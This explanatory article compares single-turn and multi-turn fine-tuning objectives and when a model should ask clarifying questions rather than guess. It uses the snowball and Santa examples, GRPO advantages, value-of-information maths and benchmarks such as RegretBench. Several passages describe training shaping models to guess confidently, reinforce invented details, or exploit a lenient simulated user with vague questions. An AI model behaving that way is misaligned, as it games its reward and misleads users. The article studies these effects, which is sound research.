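# Single-turn and multi-turn objectives in language model fine-tuning: when to answer at once and when to wait for information

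## What do single-turn and multi-turn training objectives reward?

Pretraining teaches a large language model to continue text of almost any kind, and fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise a quantity called the objective. A single-turn objective scores each reply by itself, while a multi-turn objective scores a reply by how the conversation continues or ends. Established methods mostly score the immediate reply, as Wu, Galley and colleagues observed in *COLLABLLM* (2025).

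The choice between single-turn and multi-turn objectives makes a large difference when a request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information that the right answer depends on, and little difference otherwise.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, use a school arithmetic problem to explain a test in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. In the full version, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. If the melting is steady, he loses 8 an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 5 hours. In the version cut into pieces, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Four more messages mention the fight with his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. After the first message, any reader can see that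 numbers are missing. After the fourth, the problem looks complete, and a model that answers then will correctly divide 60 by 20 but give the wrong answer, 3 hours, because the user has not yet mentioned the melting.

### How fine-tuning produces a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides fine-tuning into three methods, which developers usually combine. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies token by token. A model that has only been pretrained may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, but after supervised fine-tuning it answers that the capital is Paris.

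Preference training uses judgments of which of two replies is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to those judgments. The reward model gives a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the judgments:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

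The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when $y_1$ scores 2 points higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce replies that score higher. Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) applies reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can check the answer. For the snowball problem, the program would give a reward of 1 if it finds the number 5 in the reply and 0 if not.

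Reinforcement learning scores rollouts, which are replies or whole conversations that the model generates during training. Lambert explains that in standard RLHF, a rollout is one prompt and one reply, and the next prompt comes from a dataset, so the model's reply doesn't affect what it reads next. A longer rollout has several turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. People are too slow and too expensive to write the user messages for all the conversations that training requires, so researchers use a user simulator, a language model that receives a goal and the conversation so far and writes what a user with that goal might say next.

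### The two objectives in symbols

The single-turn objective is the expected reward of one reply to one prompt:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply. $D$ is the set of training prompts, $x$ is a prompt from it, $y$ is the model's reply, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward from a reward model or a checking program. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many prompts and replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this setup, in which the training environment presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull brings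 one payout and has no later consequences. In practice, developers also subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, to keep it from exploiting quirks of the reward. The formulas here omit this penalty because it can be added to a multi-turn objective too.

The multi-turn objective is the expected reward of a whole conversation:

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G,\; t_{1:K} \sim (\pi,\, U)}\big[\, R^*(t_{1:K} \mid g) \,\big].$$

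$G$ is a collection of user goals and $g$ is one of them, such as finding out when Jay will have his 60 snowballs. $U$ is the user or the user simulator. The conversation $t_{1:K}$ has $K$ turns, and each turn $t_j$ consists of the user's message $u_j$ and the model's reply $m_j$. $R^*$ is the score of the whole conversation, given the user's goal. The symbols $g$, $t_{1:K}$ and $R^*$ come from Wu and colleagues. The model cannot see $g$ directly and has to work from the messages.

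In $J_{\text{single}}$, the prompt is fixed before the model writes anything, while in $J_{\text{multi}}$, each later user message depends on what the model has already written. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, model this as a decision process in which the state is the dialogue so far, the action is the model's next reply, and the user's response produces the next state. Feedback arrives only at the final state. With a single step, the process reduces to the bandit problem.

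A reward for the whole conversation still has to say something about each reply, because replies are what the model produces. Write $h_j$ for everything up to and including the user's $j$-th message. The multi-turn score of the reply $m_j$ is then

$$Q(h_j, m_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R^*(t_{1:K} \mid g) \;\big|\; h_j, m_j \,\big],$$

the average final score over all the ways in which the conversation could go on from there. Suppose that $R^*$ is 1 when the last answer is right and 0 otherwise, and that the model responds to the user's opening message by asking how fast Jay works. A program that checks this reply for the number 5 gives it nothing. Its multi-turn score is the probability that a conversation with this opening ends at 5 hours.

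Scoring each reply separately and adding up the scores is not equivalent to scoring the whole conversation. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model may earn a high reward for writing a good introduction when asked, and another for a good list of conclusions later, even though the parts do not fit together.

$R^*$ is also a matter of design, and researchers have filled it in quite differently. Wu and colleagues add a score for the final solution to a score for the user's experience:

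$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S\big(\text{final solution},\, y_g\big) \;-\; \min\big[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1\big] \;+\; R_{\text{LLM}}(t).$$

$S$ compares the final solution with a reference solution $y_g$. The middle term charges for the length of the conversation at a rate $\lambda$, up to a limit of 1, and $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is another language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of qualities such as engagement. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, work with requests for images. They remove a set $H$ of details from a full description, give the model the rest, and reward it for what it gets back:

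$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, \chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}.$$

In this formula, $y$ is the model's final description, $w_i$ is the importance of detail $i$, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if $y$ contains that detail and 0 otherwise. If two details are missing, with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, a model that recovers only the first scores 0.75. Lang and colleagues use judgments of which of two complete conversations is better instead of a numerical score.

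These choices determine how much asking a question reduces the reward. If $R^*$ depends only on the last answer, a model loses no reward by asking ten questions instead of one. With a length penalty, a question raises the total reward only if it improves the last answer enough to offset the penalty for the added length.

### Three meanings of "single-turn"

Researchers use "single-turn" to describe data, rewards and prompts. Data are single-turn when each training example holds one user message and one reply. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the openly published recipes for training language models rely mainly on such data. A reward is single-turn when it depends only on the next reply. Some authors also call a prompt single-turn when it is complete enough to answer in one turn.

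The three do not have to go together. A dataset of long dialogues can still be used with a single-turn reward. Lambert describes the standard way of "unrolling" a dialogue for supervised fine-tuning, which turns a conversation of $N$ turns into $N$ examples. Each example has the model predict one reply from everything before it and leaves out everything after it. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent step is to replace the prompt $x$ with the history $h_j$, and the formula for $J_{\text{single}}$ stays the same. If a developer unrolls the snowball conversation, the example for turn 4 contains three earlier exchanges and a target of 60, and ends just before the message about the melting.

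A long conversation can also have no missing information. The test that Graf and colleagues built has up to eight user messages, but each is a self-contained request on a related topic. Laban and Hayashi call such conversations episodic, since they can be split into subtasks and each subtask evaluated on its own. A model can do well on them without ever holding back an answer. A dataset of single exchanges, meanwhile, may contain many requests that leave out needed information. "Recommend a laptop", an example from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), includes neither a budget nor a purpose. Some requests like this never reach the training data. InstructGPT's human labelers were told to infer what the user meant as best they could and to skip prompts in which the task was very unclear.

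| Training example | Exchanges in the data | What the reward looks at | Complete request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole snowball problem, answer checked by a program | one | the next reply | yes |
| "Recommend a laptop", reply scored by a reward model | one | the next reply | no |
| Snowball conversation, unrolled at turn 4 | several | the next reply | no, though it looks so |
| Snowball conversation, scored at its end | several | the whole conversation | only from turn 5 |

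A developer who announces "multi-turn training" may have added dialogues, incomplete prompts, or a reward for the whole conversation. Only the last of these replaces $J_{\text{single}}$ with $J_{\text{multi}}$. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) makes the same distinction between reinforcement learning on single responses and methods that optimise entire conversation trajectories.

### Asking, abstaining and waiting

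When the user has said only that Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight, the model can make an answer attempt, which is a reply that offers a full solution, right or wrong. It can instead ask a clarifying question, such as how many snowballs Jay needs, or abstain by saying only that it doesn't have enough information. It can also wait, holding back a final answer until later turns supply the missing information, whether or not it asks for it.

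Laban and Hayashi sort replies into finer categories. Clarification (one brief question) and interrogation (several questions) are both forms of asking. Their refusal category, in which the model declines to answer and requests nothing, is abstention. In discussion, the model works on the problem without answering or asking, for instance by setting up the equation and leaving the rates blank. A model can wait this way. A hedging reply offers several answers, each under its own assumption, such as 3 hours if no snowballs melt and longer if some do. Hedging is harder to classify because it gives the user something to work with without committing the model to one answer.

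A model that asks for missing information can solve the problem after the user replies, whereas abstention has no built-in second step. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) contrasts a model that passively refuses a flawed question with one that identifies the missing information and requests it. If a question $x$ is answerable, the second model solves it at once. Otherwise it produces a query $q$, receives the user's response $a$, and then solves the problem from $x$, $q$ and $a$.

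Waiting for information is a pattern across turns, so no single reply shows it. Suppose a model replies, "I can't work that out from what you've told me." The conversation may end there, or the user may add the numbers and get the right answer two turns later. A reward based only on that reply has to be the same in both cases, but a reward based on the whole conversation can differ.

### Users who volunteer facts and users who withhold them

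Whether waiting helps depends on the user. In Laban and Hayashi's test, the simulated user reveals at most one new piece of the task per turn, picks the piece that best fits the conversation, and keeps revealing pieces even if the model never asks. A model can do well with such a user by waiting, without asking questions, until it has the facts it needs. A wrong answer doesn't end the conversation, which continues until the model answers correctly or the user has nothing left to reveal.

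Zhang and colleagues' simulated user is much less forthcoming. It has the complete request but reveals a hidden fact only when the model asks a question that matches it in meaning. Irrelevant or repeated questions get an uninformative reply, and the conversation ends as soon as the model commits to an answer. M R and colleagues also tell their simulator never to volunteer a detail, and they limit its patience, so it may decline further questions. The simulator prompt in *When and What to Ask* (2026) also restricts the user to answering the question just asked. With users like these, a model that waits without asking gets no new information, and in Zhang and colleagues' setting, a model that answers too early can no longer get the facts that are still hidden.

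A simulated user can also be too helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a cooperative simulated user that revealed the next part of its goal in response to vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add. The model under training ended up repeating vague questions, and the researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. Because $J_{\text{multi}}$ depends on $U$, changing $U$ can change which behaviour the objective favours.

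This matters most at the fourth turn of the snowball problem. The user has given a rate and a target, and nothing in the conversation hints at a further fact. If the user is going to mention the melting anyway, the model only has to treat its answer of 3 hours as provisional for one more turn. A cooperative user would probably mention it if the model asked whether anything else affects the count. If the user answers only specific questions, the model would have to think of melting without being told.

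## When is a direct answer better than a question?

A question takes the user's time, so it is worth asking only if the reply changes the model's answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) discuss the example of a user who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. The model can guess which film the user means, name both actors, or ask.

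### Guessing or asking

Call each possible meaning of the request, or each way of filling in its missing facts, a reading. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest reading, $q$ the probability that the model answers correctly once it knows the reading, and $a$ the cost of a question to the user. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Then

$$\text{guess} = pq, \qquad \text{ask} = q - a, \qquad \text{so asking wins when } q(1-p) > a.$$

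Suppose that 70% of the people who ask about Santa mean the 1947 film, so $p = 0.7$. If the model always answers correctly once it knows which film the user means ($q = 1$), a question is worth asking when the penalty for asking is below 0.3. At $q = 0.6$ the limit drops to 0.18, because four in ten answers would be wrong even after the user has explained. A complete request has only one reading, so $p = 1$, the limit is zero, and asking any question is a loss.

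This comparison assumes that the user replies and that the reply resolves the ambiguity. If a useful reply comes only with probability $s$, and the model guesses when it doesn't get one, asking is better when $s\,q(1-p) > a$. With $s = 0.5$, the limit of 0.3 falls to 0.15. When nobody can reply, as in an overnight job, a model that stops to ask delivers nothing, while a guess is still worth $pq$. The model does better to guess and state its assumption, which takes a few words and lets the user spot a wrong reading later. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research for a user, treats guessing with a stated assumption as distinct from asking and from answering with no sign of noticing a gap.

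The model also has to rely on its own estimate of $p$, which can be very wrong. At the fourth turn of the snowball problem, if the model has not accounted for melting, its estimate of $p$ will be close to 1 and a question will seem not worth asking.

### Answering several readings at once

A reply that names both actors spares the user a turn but gives them more to read. If the reply covers the user's reading with probability $P$, and its extra words cost $w$, it is worth $Pq - w$. Take $q = 1$, a likeliest reading at 0.7, a second at 0.2, and extra words that cost 0.05:

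| Reply | Value | Question costs 0.1 | Question costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the likeliest reading | $pq$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Answer the two likeliest readings | $Pq - w$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ask | $q - a$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A second actor's name adds almost nothing to $w$, but $w$ is much larger for a request such as a five-day itinerary for Switzerland. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and lists three possible budgets, four kinds of activity and four kinds of travelling party. That makes 48 combinations, too many for a reader to want an itinerary for each.

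Experiments that leave out $w$ favour long answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, answered the Santa question with a list of four productions and their actors. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let it reason before replying, its direct answers outscored every method they tried that could ask questions. They did not deduct points for length or for covering interpretations the user did not have in mind.

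In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) measured both the quality and the word count of GPT-4's replies. In their test, a simulated user wants a film that meets up to four conditions but mentions only some of them. GPT-4 recommends films at once, offers options for different cases, or first asks about up to three missing conditions. Asking scored nothing on the first turn but led to better recommendations on the second, especially when the user had revealed one condition or none. Replies with options for different cases scored lower than plain recommendations because the score was an average over every film listed, and many of those films were irrelevant. Questions were the shortest replies on average, whether the request was vague or complete. However, the word count covers only the chatbot's first reply and leaves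 out the user's typing and the recommendation that follows, so it understates how much reading and typing a question requires.

### Costly mistakes and cheap corrections

Some wrong answers do harm as well as failing to help. An agent that books the wrong flight to London has spent the user's money. If every wrong answer costs an additional $L$, asking wins when

$$(1+L)\,q(1-p) > a.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 1$, a question is worth at most 0.05 when mistakes are harmless and at most 0.5 when $L = 9$. A large $L$ can also make abstaining better than answering. If $q = 0.6$ and $L = 4$, an answer is worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1$ even after the user has clarified the request, so the model should say that it can't answer reliably.

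In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that a common rule, asking questions until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, fails to account for the stakes. A correct guess at an animal is worth 1 in one of their games, and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10 in another. A threshold of 90% treats the two alike, although the same doubt puts ten times as much utility at risk in the second. When each question reduced utility by 0.01, a rule that weighed the expected gain from asking against this penalty reached a combined utility of 14.14 on the two games, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold they found.

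In the opposite case, the user can correct a mistake with a short message. If the only harm from a wrong reading is the burden $c$ of correcting it, then guessing first is worth $q - (1-p)c$, and asking is better only when $a < (1-p)c$. With $p = 0.7$, a correction has to be more than three times as burdensome as a question for asking to be better. Much everyday use of chatbots is probably like this, since a user who wanted the 1994 film can just say so.

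Current agents already adjust, at least roughly, how often they ask questions to the stakes and the user's time. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for questioning a simulated user. The model used it 0.99 times per task when a missing detail was critical and the user was a supervisor, and 0.22 times when the detail was harmless and the user was a busy executive. Developers can also train a model to adjust to a penalty for asking questions that is given in its prompt.

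### Estimating what a question is worth

The reasoning is older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and credits Rao and Daumé with using it to rank clarifying questions in 2018. In its general form, the model holds a belief $b$, a probability for each reading. $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best answer it can give on that belief. If the user gives reply $y$, the belief changes to $b_y$, and the value of information of the question is

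$$\text{VoI} = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

In the film example, $V(b)$ is $pq$ and the value after either reply is $q$, so the difference is again $q(1-p)$. The general form also covers partial replies, more than two readings, and questions whose replies make no difference. For example, a model that asks whom Jay is going to fight will learn that it is his sister, but this doesn't help it determine the number of hours, so the question has a value of zero even though it removes uncertainty. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests this distinction with planning problems in which a solver calculates how much worse the plan could get if a given fact stays unknown. It also includes matching facts that leave the plan unchanged, to catch agents that ask about everything.

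A chatbot has no solver, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the language model estimate each quantity itself. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. For question answering it works as follows:

1. The model proposes five readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and rates it against every reading. The weighted average of the ratings is the value of answering now.
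3. It drafts five questions. For each question and each reading it imagines the user's reply, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that.
4. It subtracts the cost of the words. The user sets a budget, such as 100 words to read and 50 to write per message. Messages within the budget are free, and the cost then climbs to 1 at twice the budget, so reading a message of 125 words costs 0.25.
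5. It asks the best question if that comes out ahead of answering, and answers otherwise.

The second step is the least reliable because the model has no reference answer to check its draft against. Its rating mostly reflects whether the draft addresses the reading, and only loosely whether the draft is true. A model that is confidently wrong about films will overestimate $q$ and therefore the benefit of asking.

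The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user and a language model that graded the final answer from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.495 when it answered directly. With the smallest word budget, REVOIR asked 1.9 questions per conversation and scored 0.537. With the largest, it asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The first two questions raised the score by about 0.04, and the next three or four raised it by less than 0.02. The same model scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions when it was prompted to reason step by step and then decide whether to ask or answer, so REVOIR's main advantage on this model was that it needed fewer questions.

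The difference was clearer when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. At the largest budget, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation and relied partly on corrections, while a rule that asks until uncertainty is low enough increased its questions from 3.9 to 9.9. Extra reasoning did not replace the calculation. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers did not improve consistently.

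In a second test, an agent prepared meals for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, which satisfied 44%. It also beat a policy of always asking by about six percentage points. These results depended on including example users in the prompt. Without them, REVOIR only matched the policy of always asking, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

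REVOIR estimates the value of each question as if the model had to answer right after the user's reply. This one-step estimate can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another. After the first snowball message, Jay's rate and his target are each useless without the other, so the estimate gives a question about either one almost no value. Asking for both in a single message would avoid the problem.

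The value of further questions declines faster in some tasks than in others. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) required an agent that writes database queries to ask a set number of questions first. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, an average of 3 percentage points per additional question. On the scale used here, the eight additional questions were worth asking as a group only if the burden on the user averaged less than 0.03 per question.

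### Why accuracy is not enough

A model that asks many questions may reach the right answer and still be tiresome to use. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark that scores both whether the answer is right and how tiresome the questioning is. Each item has an ambiguous request, a list of hidden readings, and the attributes that distinguish them. If the request is to say where Fort Amsterdam is, for example, the distinguishing attribute is the country or city. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. A program matches each question to one of the attributes, and a simulated user replies according to one of the hidden readings.

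The reward is 1 for ending on the right reading and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for every token the model writes, minus penalties for questions that separate no readings, for questions after the matter is settled, and for failing to commit. Regret compares that reward with the reward of a reference planner, a program that works directly with the list of readings:

$$\text{regret} = R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}, \qquad \text{normalised regret} = \frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{immediate}}}.$$

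$R_{\text{immediate}}$ is the reward of the best policy that answers without asking. A normalised regret of 0 matches the planner, 1 is no better than answering at once, and anything higher is worse. Five of the models that Ta and colleagues tested on factual questions show the spread:

| Model | Right reading | Questions asked | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
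| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout find the right reading equally often, but Scout asks nearly twice as many questions and loses almost all the benefit. K2Think V2 is about as accurate as DeepSeek but has by far the worst reward. Most of the shortfall comes from the token charge, whose rate the benchmark designers chose. Even without that charge, its other penalties would reduce its reward to about 0.27, still well below the leading models. The best models gain slightly less than half as much from asking as the planner does, though the planner is given the list of readings and they are not.

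Without any training, Ta and colleagues also tried adding to the prompt either a sample dialogue with a single well-aimed question or a short explanation of when to ask and when to answer, with good and bad examples. The explanation worked better, but it raised the reward of Qwen 3.5 Flash only from 0.566 to 0.586 and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 0.565 to 0.575. The user's behaviour had a larger effect. When the simulated user sometimes contradicted himself, Qwen's reward fell to 0.400 and the model asked more than twice as many questions. In product search, where a request may fit many items, the best of three models had a normalised regret of 0.99, so asking questions was almost no better than recommending a product immediately.

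RegretBench can't show whether a model recognizes when to answer without asking a question. It excludes requests with one dominant reading, such as what Neymar is known for, and draws the hidden reading at random with equal odds, so every item has a low $p$. A model that asked one good question on every request could do well on this benchmark and still annoy users whose requests were already complete.

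### What people preferred

Simulated users get impatient only if someone programs them to, but *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which real people brought their own health questions. In the first, ten people who wanted to understand a symptom tried two chatbots. One answered immediately and then asked for details. The other had instructions to ask at least four questions before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the second, and several compared it to talking to a doctor or another person. For these people the cost $a$ of asking was small, and perhaps negative, since they took the questions as a sign that the answer would fit them.

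In the second study, a chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end. Only one participant in ten answered the questions directly. Others overlooked them or thought they were rhetorical. Adding questions after an answer may therefore make the response longer without getting any information from the user.

The researchers then put the questions in the main column and the current best answer in a column beside it. In a randomised study, 130 people used this version and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose first reply contained no question in 90% of conversations. They preferred the version with questions for helpfulness, understanding their goal and tailoring its replies to their situation. They had no clear preference when asked which was more efficient or which they would choose for a future topic. Conversations about symptoms grew from 3.3 turns to 5.0, while those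 on other health topics did not get significantly longer.

The evidence that people prefer a delayed answer comes from the ten participants in the first study, all of whom had symptoms to explain. The larger study compared an answer plus questions with an answer alone, but it also changed the layout, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the questions. It also measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was correct.

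### How often requests leave something out

The harm done by always answering at once depends partly on how often requests are incomplete. Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classified more than 23% as missing information important enough to make a good answer difficult, as in a request for parking near 72nd Street. Malaviya and colleagues later studied 3,580 requests from five test sets, including 2,500 from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labelled 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous. Three models asked whether each request needed more context all agreed that 1,881 of them, or 53%, did.

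The counts differ, from a fifth to a half, largely because they use different definitions. For example, "How do antibiotics work?" can be answered as it stands, though a better answer would consider what the user already knows. Both counts also rely on language models as judges. They date from 2024, so they may not describe what people type into chatbots now.

Even at the lower figure, a model should not handle all requests the same way. Suppose 23% of requests are underspecified with $p = 0.7$, the rest are complete, and $q = 1$. A model that always asks does better than one that always answers only if the penalty for a question is less than $0.23 \times 0.3 \approx 0.07$. A model that can tell the two kinds of request apart gains from asking about the underspecified ones at any penalty up to 0.3. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) trains a model to make that distinction, using disagreement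 among several models' answers as the sign that a request is unclear.

Without such training, models can ask far too few questions. Zhang and colleagues removed details from 100 requests, showed two people the vague and complete versions side by side, and asked whether each vague request called for a question. Both people said yes for at least 96% of the requests that were vague about the user's intent and for all of those that were vague throughout. Qwen3.5-27B, with no instruction to ask, asked a question on 1.6% and 2.0% of these two kinds of request, respectively. The two people did not have to wait for an answer themselves, and seeing the missing details may have made the gaps more obvious to them.

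## Why does scoring only the next reply discourage questions?

A clarifying question receives no credit under a single-turn correctness reward because it contains no answer to check. When a request is underspecified, the model therefore maximizes its expected reward by guessing the answer most likely to be correct.

### The best reply under a correctness reward

Suppose that a program compares the model's one final answer with an answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a prompt $x$, the expected reward is

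$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\; P(y \text{ matches the key} \mid x).$$

This is a weighted average of the replies' chances of being right, so no mixture of replies can beat the likeliest one. Take the question about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and suppose that the key is Edmund Gwenn 70% of the time and Richard Attenborough 30% of the time:

| What the model does | Expected single-turn reward | Value to the user if a question costs 0.1 |
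|---|---|---|
| Always answers Gwenn | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Answers Gwenn 70% of the time, Attenborough 30% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Asks which film the user means | 0 | 0.90 |
| Says only "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Changing how much a question burdens the user does not change the middle column. Even if users enjoyed answering questions, a guess with a 1% chance of being right would score higher than a question. A model that always guesses has optimised this objective correctly, and a more powerful training method would only make it guess more consistently.

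Although the reward favours guessing, it doesn't favour sounding sure, because a program that checks only the name gives "Probably Edmund Gwenn" and "Edmund Gwenn" the same score.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$, keeps some questions alive. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\bar r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

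where $\bar r(x,y)$ is the expected reward of reply $y$. A question has $\bar r = 0$ and keeps its original weight. If $\beta = 0.01$, a guess that is right one time in twenty has its weight multiplied by $e^{5}$, or about 148. A model that started out asking nine times in ten, and making that guess otherwise, would end up asking about 6% of the time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. They call a grader binary if it gives every reply 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the model's best reply, whatever the model believes about which answers will be accepted, because some answer might score 1. They say that requests for clarification also get no credit under this kind of grading. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade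 this way. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but even there an "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Suppose two models know the same things, but one says when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on all nine benchmarks, so developers who want to lead the rankings have a reason to prefer it. Kalai and colleagues think this is why guessing persists after the fine-tuning that should reduce it. They support this with the proof and the count of benchmarks, but they did not test whether changing how a benchmark is graded leads developers to train their models differently.

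"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is mainly about facts that a model doesn't know, not unclear requests. Its definition of an error doesn't cover a model that writes about cellphones when the user asked about phones and meant landlines. The point about grading should still apply, because a model that is unsure what the user meant is also unsure which answer the grader will accept.

They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the test instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. A model that gives the Santa question a 70% chance of meaning the 1947 film would then do better to say "I don't know". But if the grader still scores only one reply, a clarifying question can earn at most 0 points, the same as abstaining.

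### How GRPO scores a question

In practice, training doesn't calculate the best reply. It samples replies and makes the better ones more likely. A common algorithm for verifiable-reward training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, use with eight rollouts per prompt. It scores each rollout against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

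$G$ is the number of rollouts, $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th rollout, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages have a stronger effect, up to a limit on how much the model may change in one step.

Suppose the prompt is only the opening message of the snowball problem, which asks how long it will take until Jay is ready. The correct answer is 5 hours. In eight rollouts, the model guesses a number six times and asks a question twice. One of the guesses happens to be 5, so the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is 0.331.

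| Rollouts | Reward of each | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lucky guess | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 5 wrong guesses | 0 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| 2 questions | 0 | −0.38 | −0.76 |

Each of the two questions gets the same advantage as a wrong guess. Because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, the six guesses total +0.76 and the two questions total −0.76. Any group that contains both a question and a correct guess therefore shifts the model away from asking and towards guessing.

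The +2.65 also applies to everything in the lucky rollout. If the model reached 5 hours by inventing a rate and a target for Jay, training makes it more likely to invent such details again.

The quality of a question doesn't affect its score. "How many snowballs can he make in an hour?" and "Who is he fighting?" both get an advantage of −0.38, although only the first would help the model solve the problem. If the rollouts had continued to the end of the conversation and both questions had led to the right answer, each would have had an advantage of +1.29.

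When none of the guesses is right, all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, about 47% of groups with six guesses include a correct one. If the chance is 1%, only about 6% do. Questions never get a positive advantage in any group, and they disappear faster on requests where a guess is more likely to be right.

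### Annotators who judge a question before anyone answers it

Annotators in preference training can prefer a question to an answer, but they usually read the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply only. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why chatbots so rarely ask clarifying questions. An annotator can judge a finished answer as it stands, but a question's value depends on the user's response and the model's next message, which the annotator does not see. So annotators may prefer what the paper calls "complete but presumptuous answers". In its example, GPT-4 and Gemini both answer a question about football by assuming that the user means one particular sport.

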